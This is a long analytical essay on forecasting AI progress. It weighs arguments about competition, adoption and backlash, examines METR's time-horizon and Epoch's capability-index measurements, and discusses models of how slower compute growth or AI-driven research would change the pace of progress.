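Competition is a strong argument against restraint by one country or company acting alone. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of an equally fast rival and stops work. The frontier stands still until the rival catches up, then advances at the old pace. Even if the leader's pause lasts longer, it delays the frontier by only six months. The delay is longer if the rival has been copying the leader, because the rival slows down too.

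Vinge's argument applies less to restraint by everyone at once. He imagined governments that were all afraid, but he assumed that somebody would always carry on, and didn't consider governments that had agreed to stop and could check on one another. He also didn't say how fast the work would continue. If competition kept AI research going everywhere, but at half its present speed, that would be consistent with both his claim and Leicht's.

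Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises *AI 2027* as a scenario in which the United States and China compete through corporate espionage and an arms build-up. By the time a cheap AI worker reaches the market, the American president is so committed to AI that he ignores pleas to regulate it.

Leicht thinks this misreads the president's incentives. The administration promised voters jobs, so he considers it extremely likely to crack down on AI when AI starts taking them. If it didn't, a Democratic candidate in 2028 or the state governments could win support by doing so. He may be right about voters, but the race argument depends on what officials fear most. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives an argument that would turn a frightened official against a crackdown, which is that America must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their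 means of attack. In the toy model, this kind of alarm adds to both the drive and the friction, and the net effect could be faster progress.

### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil addressed the objection that every technology eventually runs into a technical limit. He agreed that each method of computing follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argued that a new method takes over each time, so computing power overall keeps growing exponentially. He counted five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Across 49 machines, the computing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

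Kurzweil doesn't think the succession is luck. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors were already used in radios and could replace them. In a later talk, he said that as people see one method nearing its end, pressure grows for research to create the next.

He also wrote down a model. Computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing in use, which is spending (N) times power per dollar:

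V = aW

growth of W per year = b × N × V

Here *a* and *b* are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives growth of abN × W. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially, because the more of it there is, the faster it increases. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially.

Human decisions enter this model only through N. Kurzweil explains that better computers attract more money, but in his equations spending rises with time, regardless of how good the computers are or what anyone thinks of them. Halving N halves the growth rate. So the succession of S-curves is a reply to people who expect engineers to run out of ideas, but not to Leicht, who expects people to withdraw money or permission. Customers who wanted faster computers created the pressure to find a successor to the vacuum tube, and a public that dreaded computers would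 have created less.

### Inevitability as a belief about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the two sides disagree mainly about history and only secondarily about machines. Anyone who believes that AI will inevitably transform society has to assume that long-run patterns of technological change will continue, and no experiment can establish that. The historian Henry Adams made the same assumption in 1909 when he extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

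Sceptics rely on history too. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, held that anything subject to competition follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Kurzweil replied that he and Modis differed only over how long the curves would take to flatten, and past data can't settle that.

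According to Fisher and Severini, whether progress slows itself depends on how fast bottlenecks multiply relative to innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, it advances steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating. As evidence for bottlenecks, they cite economists' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But lower output per researcher slows progress only if the number of researchers doesn't grow enough to compensate, and AI may supply many more.

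Their most important claim for forecasting is that if superhuman AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A government or company that thinks such AI is inevitable has a strong reason to try to build it first, so Vinge's argument would help to create the race it describes.

Fisher and Severini do not test whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. Some of it would surely be the same, because a company that saw AI only as profitable software would still improve it to earn more. Belief in a decisive prize explains the haste better than the research itself, since it explains why companies spend so far ahead of their revenue and why governments treat a rival's lead as a threat.

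One competitor can't end a race by ceasing to believe in it, so Fisher and Severini's argument is most useful to people trying to arrange restraint among many parties. It suggests that part of their task is to change the expectation of a race.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a much-discussed alternative to *AI 2027*, appeared two weeks after it. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank divide the process into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try the product, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt to it, which may require new habits, structures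 or laws.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the later limits are mostly outside the technology. More capable AI doesn't change liability rules or reform agencies. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to be careful. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

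In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Their thesis is easy to mistake for a forecast that AI itself will stall. They were puzzled to win converts when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since how good the model was would not have been evidence for or against their view.

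The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that *AI as Normal Technology* looks at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can use ChatGPT without waiting for approval. The post cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because people can instruct a chatbot in ordinary language, they don't need a committee or a training course to start using it.

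Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. A product can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, but they count a technology as diffused only when people use it substantially for real work. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

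That last figure also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. GPT-5 picked the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The obstacle had been users' habits, and the company removed it by changing the product, but no company can change malpractice law that way.

The two camps differ most over which adopters matter. In the AI Futures Project's account, only three do: the AI companies, the government and the military. It expects the companies first to use AI to improve AI until it reaches superintelligence, which could then persuade bureaucracies to cut their own red tape. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object to forecasts of this kind, in which AI acts as a universal solvent for human institutions. Cleverness alone seldom gets a rule changed, so their objection is strong against the claim about bureaucracies. It is much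 weaker against the claim that companies will use AI to improve AI, because an AI company needs hardly anyone's permission to use its own model.

### Does slow adoption slow development?

Slow adoption could hold back capability if developers have to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which still couldn't drive in snow after 20 years of development. AlphaZero could play millions of games at no risk to anyone, while Waymo had to test each new version of its software in slow, careful road trials. A technology that improves only through such trials can't improve faster than people adopt it.

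The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, self-driving has taken so long because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and its ability to learn from fewer may improve like any other skill. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, since a teenager has 16 years of experience of the physical world before the first lesson. But it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades of trials.

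In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, narrowed the disagreement further. Narayanan thought that AI would have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where errors are costly. Cotra thought that practice on cheap tasks might carry over to expensive ones. For example, ten million attempts at video games might cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Narayanan agreed that such strong transfer would count against his argument for a speed limit. He also said that his views would change substantially if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems rapidly gaining authority over broad areas of work.

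The speed limit is weakest in AI research. The company that develops the model also uses it, its staff are keen early adopters, and a failed experiment wastes compute but hurts nobody. The company can go through all four of Narayanan's stages internally. If this is enough to keep the best models improving, slow adoption by hospitals and courts will limit what AI does for the world long before it limits what the best AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to overcome the outside limits, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

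AI companies also need the revenue that adoption brings. Cotra suspected that they were making only as many products as they needed to keep investors interested while they pursued superintelligence. Narayanan replied that they had been forced into much more product work than they had hoped. So far a minority of eager customers seems to have provided enough revenue. The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for each year of progress at the frontier, even though most institutions have barely adapted. A few more tenfold rises would exceed what eager customers alone can spend, so continued growth at this rate would require wider adoption.

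Leicht's frictions and Narayanan's speed limit are both reasons to expect slower progress, but they partly exclude each other. If institutions adopt AI slowly, customers use less compute and fewer people lose their jobs, so more chips remain for research and the public is less angry. Progress is then more likely to stall for lack of money. If institutions adopt AI quickly, there is more money, but also more competition for chips and more backlash. A forecaster who adds a full delay for slow adoption to a full delay for backlash is therefore combining effects from two different scenarios.

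## What measurements of AI capability show

If friction rises with speed, as Leicht argues, very fast progress should meet resistance, and the effect should eventually appear in measurements of AI capability. To detect this effect, researchers need a measure that rises as AI improves and keeps its meaning from year to year. Ordinary test scores stop at 100%, and the best models often get close to that soon after a test comes out. Forecasters therefore rely mostly on two measures with no upper limit, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

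### Timing AI against people

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. Task lengths range from seconds to about 30 hours. Each AI then attempts every task several times.

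Next, METR fits a curve for each model, which gives its chance of success on a task of any length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and *β* (beta) to best fit the model's record of passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was roughly *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

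The hours measure how hard a task is, and an AI usually finishes much faster than a person does. A 50% horizon also combines tasks of similar length on which the AI's odds of success differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its professionals start each task without background, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

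### The doubling time

METR's first paper on the method, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured many of the models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but recent models had improved much faster.

| Models | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth in a year |
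|---|---|---|
| Released 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. The new set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, so the steeper line may well be more accurate, but extending it for three years gives a very different forecast from extending the old one.

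Several forecasts made early in 2026 now look too low. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from about five hours. Within weeks METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early in the year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

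The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a 20% chance to a time horizon above 40 hours.

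Progress has exceeded expectations by even more on problems that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested GPT-6 Astra, they estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*).

### How far to trust the hours

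In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable ways of estimating the horizon of Opus 4.6, the longest-horizon model at the time, and most gave less than the official 12 hours.

Failing easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute. METR's formula can account for these failures only by making the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better performance. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

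Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects the model's skill at the handful of optimisation problems among them rather than cheating. The horizon also depends on how long the tasks take humans, and METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR probably overestimated the tasks with the longest recorded times the most, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be. With that correction and only private tasks, the horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes.

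Even this lies just inside METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. Finding where a model starts to fail requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this made it impossible to tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

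Long tasks are hard to add because somebody has to time people doing them. A 100-hour task takes an expert two and a half working weeks, METR wants several experts for each task, and some of those experts will fail. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

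METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. If METR overstates every horizon by half, the line on its chart moves up but its slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times and the attempts that people failed. It found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and AI would have improved faster than the chart suggests.

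Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on the chart. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the present pattern.

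If task difficulty rose unusually steeply between 100 and 300 hours, the horizon would grow more slowly even if models were improving exactly as before, and an observer might mistakenly attribute the slowdown to friction such as a new law or a shortage of chips. If difficulty hardly rose over that range, the horizon would rise sharply, as it once did between 2 and 30 minutes.

### One score from many tests

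Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids human times altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it combines its benchmarks, or standard tests, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability (C), and each benchmark gets a difficulty (D) and a steepness (α). The expected score is then

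score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test, a later model scores 95% on that test and 50% on a harder one, and the newest model has taken only the harder one. Because the later model took both tests, the computer can place the newest model on the same scale as the oldest, even though those two have no test in common.

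The frontier was gaining about 15 points a year on this scale when Lifland and colleagues made their August forecasts. Anthropic seems to have sped up since then. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On METR's graph, which uses an ECI-style score, the recent trend is 29 points a year.

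dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that another description fits quite well: a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump happens once, whereas a steeper slope goes on adding points every year, so the two descriptions lead to different forecasts. METR argues against a jump alone, but outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

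A steady gain in points and exponential growth in hours may be the same progress in different units, so AI progress could be correctly described as either linear or exponential. Nguyen and Fithian gave each model an ability score without converting it into human time, and the scores lined up almost exactly with METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale.

Both measures assume that a model has one underlying level of capability. Researchers can test this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single combination accounted for 79.4% of the variation among frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. But scores for separate abilities could also rise together because newer models tend to be bigger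 and better trained in every way, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age.

Agreement between benchmarks may also be weakening. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Up to early 2024, one component accounted for as much as 92% of the variation in scores. That share fell to about 64% as companies released models trained specially for reasoning, and some gains in reasoning came with losses on tests of execution. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and mention a second component in much the same data. It is nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models, for their strength in coding and weakness in vision and mathematics.

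### Where progress is uneven

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

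Models have not shown the same progress at judging research proposals. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the models may not have got worse, but they showed no sign of the gains that the same companies' models made elsewhere in those months.

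METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. A program can check code or a proof, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

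Models do well at research judgement where somebody can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well they choose experiments on open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its experimental compute as the best attempt by any of 24 experts, and this efficiency doubles with every 4.6 ECI points. Similarly, in ronbodkin's model, AI quickly gets better at judging small experiments but more slowly at judging what is valuable. However, models have also improved quickly on some work that people judge. Scores on freelance projects, where people decide whether the work is good enough, rose sixteenfold in 13 months.

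Models with high scores also don't always do ordinary work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. Extrapolating METR's time horizons using the ECI gives frontier AI an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

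Some of that gap probably comes from the 80% threshold. If one request in five fails because the instructions are vague or a file is missing, a model can't reach 80% on tasks of any length, however capable it is. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, although four months is a short period and employees may give messier work to better models. METR found early on that AI did worse on messier tasks, so Naam's general point is sound even if the ratio of 133 is not a good measure of it.

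The trend may not be peculiar to software, even though AI capability is uneven between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, differed widely in length but grew at similar exponential rates. The method fit video understanding poorly, because the time a person needed hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed. The differences in length still matter a great deal for forecasting. If AI research needs an ability that is several years behind coding, the coding trend will give too early a date for fully automating that research.

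### Exponential or S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth might already be levelling off along an S-curve. An S-curve rises fastest at its *inflection point*. METR had written that an S-curve fitted to its data would put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

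The two fits disagree largely because they penalise errors differently. METR works with logarithms, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a 4-minute horizon as for a 4-hour one. Ge and colleagues worked with the raw horizons, so an error of 20 minutes counts the same however long the horizon is. Every model before 2024 had a horizon under ten minutes, so those models barely affect Ge and colleagues' fit, and the last few models determine the curve. On raw horizons, their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential. They admit the comparison is unfair, since METR did not try to minimise that error and its curve has fewer parameters.

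The ceiling of an S-curve of this type is exactly twice its value at the inflection point. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, from August. Doubling them gives a ceiling of roughly three to five hours, or about seven at most on METR's revised tasks. The measurements did not level off as this curve implied. Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours in the month the paper came out, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at about a working week.

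Ge and colleagues also offered a more careful model, in which an AI system's horizon is the basic language model's ability multiplied by the ability it gains from training to reason before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve. The basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they expected reasoning to pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. More than four months after that date, the horizon on METR's chart was still doubling every 3.6 months, which counts against this model as well.

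Ge and colleagues proved that if several S-curves multiply together, each starting later than the last, the result keeps growing rapidly until the final one flattens. A new breakthrough adds another curve and postpones the end of rapid growth. Kurzweil said much the same about computing hardware, but he expected a new curve to follow each time, while Ge and colleagues see no guarantee of one. Continued growth can always mean that another breakthrough has arrived, so the theory is little help in predicting when growth will stop. Ge and colleagues presented their paper as a plausible alternative, not as a rebuttal of METR.

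METR objects that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve gives no reliable estimate of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't show that there is no ceiling. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the ceiling is 1,000. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, here 4%, so a doubling time that started at 3.6 months would now be about 3.75. Reasonable variations in method can change the estimate by more than that. Yet at the current pace the horizon would reach 1,000 hours in about 17 months. The later measurements rule out a ceiling just above the models of 2025, but not one that AI would reach in 2028.

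The curve could also bend upwards. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola, which doubles in ever shorter times and reaches infinity at a particular date. Doubling times have shortened since then, which is consistent with a hyperbola but also with a single shift from a slower exponential to a faster one.

### What a fitted line leaves out

METR's trend line has a single input, each model's release date. Money, chips and laws are not separate inputs, but they affect the slope because the chart includes only models that people funded, built and decided to release. Investors' enthusiasm has made the line steeper, and whatever caution companies and governments have shown since 2019 has made it shallower. Anyone who extends the line and then makes a deduction for the usual delays and safety tests is counting them twice.

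Measuring progress by release date can make a change in company policy look like a change in technology. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-week wait like the one for Mythos Preview leaves the public frontier about 23% behind the private one. If every company always waited six weeks, the slope would not change. But if companies gradually lengthened the wait from nothing to six months over two years, the models they finished in those 24 months would come out over 30 months. The measured doubling time would rise by a quarter, even though progress inside the companies continued at the same rate.

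Separating these influences requires a model of what drives progress, such as one linking growth in compute to growth in the time horizon. The trend line alone can't show what would follow from a reaction with no precedent in the data, like a licensing law or an agreement between rival countries to slow down. The seven years of steady growth happened under light regulation and may not predict growth under stricter rules, just as Lucas argued that economic relationships observed under one policy may not hold under a new one. The effect of a new reaction would also take time to detect. Only a handful of leading models have come out since the calls for pacing in September 2026, too few to distinguish a modest slowdown from ordinary variation.

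## What models predict if computing power grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

### From compute to time horizons

The model starts from effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the gain from better algorithms (A). The 50% time horizon (Y) depends on effective compute alone:

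Y = F(A × C)

F stands for whatever smooth relationship connects the two. Taking growth rates on both sides gives

growth of Y = k × (growth of C + growth of A)

where *k* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use compute of their own (E). Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of research:

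yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

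If the growth of E changes, algorithms take some months to adjust. The last step is to suppose that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Then

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so the multiplier, k × (1 + λ/β), must also have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, any change in compute growth will change horizon growth proportionally. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier is about 1.

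These growth rates are logarithmic. Compute that grew fourfold a year would, at half the growth rate, double each year.

Suppose AI can do 8-hour tasks and the milestone is a 167-hour task, about a month of full-time work. The length of task AI can do has to double about 4.4 times to reach it. At seven months per doubling, that takes 31 months. If compute grows at half the rate, each doubling takes 14 months and the milestone is 61 months away.

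### How well the model fits

If the equations are right, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should be the same for different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

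Whitfill and colleagues then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The points flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with less text relative to its size. When the researchers replaced the compute Meta used with the least compute that could have reached the same training error, R² rose to 0.949. The slope, about 0.45, means ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

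This is decent evidence for the first part of the model, which links effective compute to horizons. It does not test the second part, in which experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues cite one estimate that λ/β is about 0.95, which would mean that the untested part accounts for nearly half of the growth in the horizon.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

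To model a realistic slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's plan for compute spending through 2030, as reported by The Information. Under the plan, compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that the 2029–30 growth rate would continue after 2030 and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the usual pace. In this scenario, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the plain trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

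The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone was already further away. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due one year later would then take two years, and one due five years later would take ten, so the delays would be one year and five years. A slowdown therefore has little effect on the next few models but a large effect on milestones a decade away.

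The forecast is also sensitive to small departures from a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tried a curve in which extra compute helps less and less. It fitted only a little better, with an R² of 0.972, but it increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

AI has since reached a time horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, without either delay. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's update of November 2026, it will reach 167 hours in about seven months. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins, so the slowdown could delay only later milestones.

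The recent pace also raises a problem for the model. With a multiplier of 1, compute must grow tenfold a year for the horizon to grow tenfold a year. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the leading companies might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, but only by using a larger share of their chips for training. So the multiplier has probably risen. New training methods may have raised it, or AI may have begun to speed up research, which the model rules out.

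### When AI does the research

In the model's main version, only compute limits the improvement of algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45%, or by the full 50% if a company short of money for chips also hired fewer people.

Better algorithms increase the number of AI systems that can do research. If a company halves the compute needed to run its models, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next improvement. If each round of improvement adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next at the same pace, progress accelerates even without new chips. This is called a *software-only singularity* or software intelligence explosion. If one began, slower growth in compute would no longer slow the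 horizon's growth proportionally. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model applies only until then.

Whether an intelligence explosion can begin depends partly on whether researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence in the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to wages. The more compute per employee a company buys in response, the easier it must be to replace one with the other, which is what the *elasticity of substitution* measures. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck however many researchers there are.

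Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 using raw compute, which would leave a software-only singularity possible. But the best models had also grown, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more compute than before. When they counted experiments of that size instead, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

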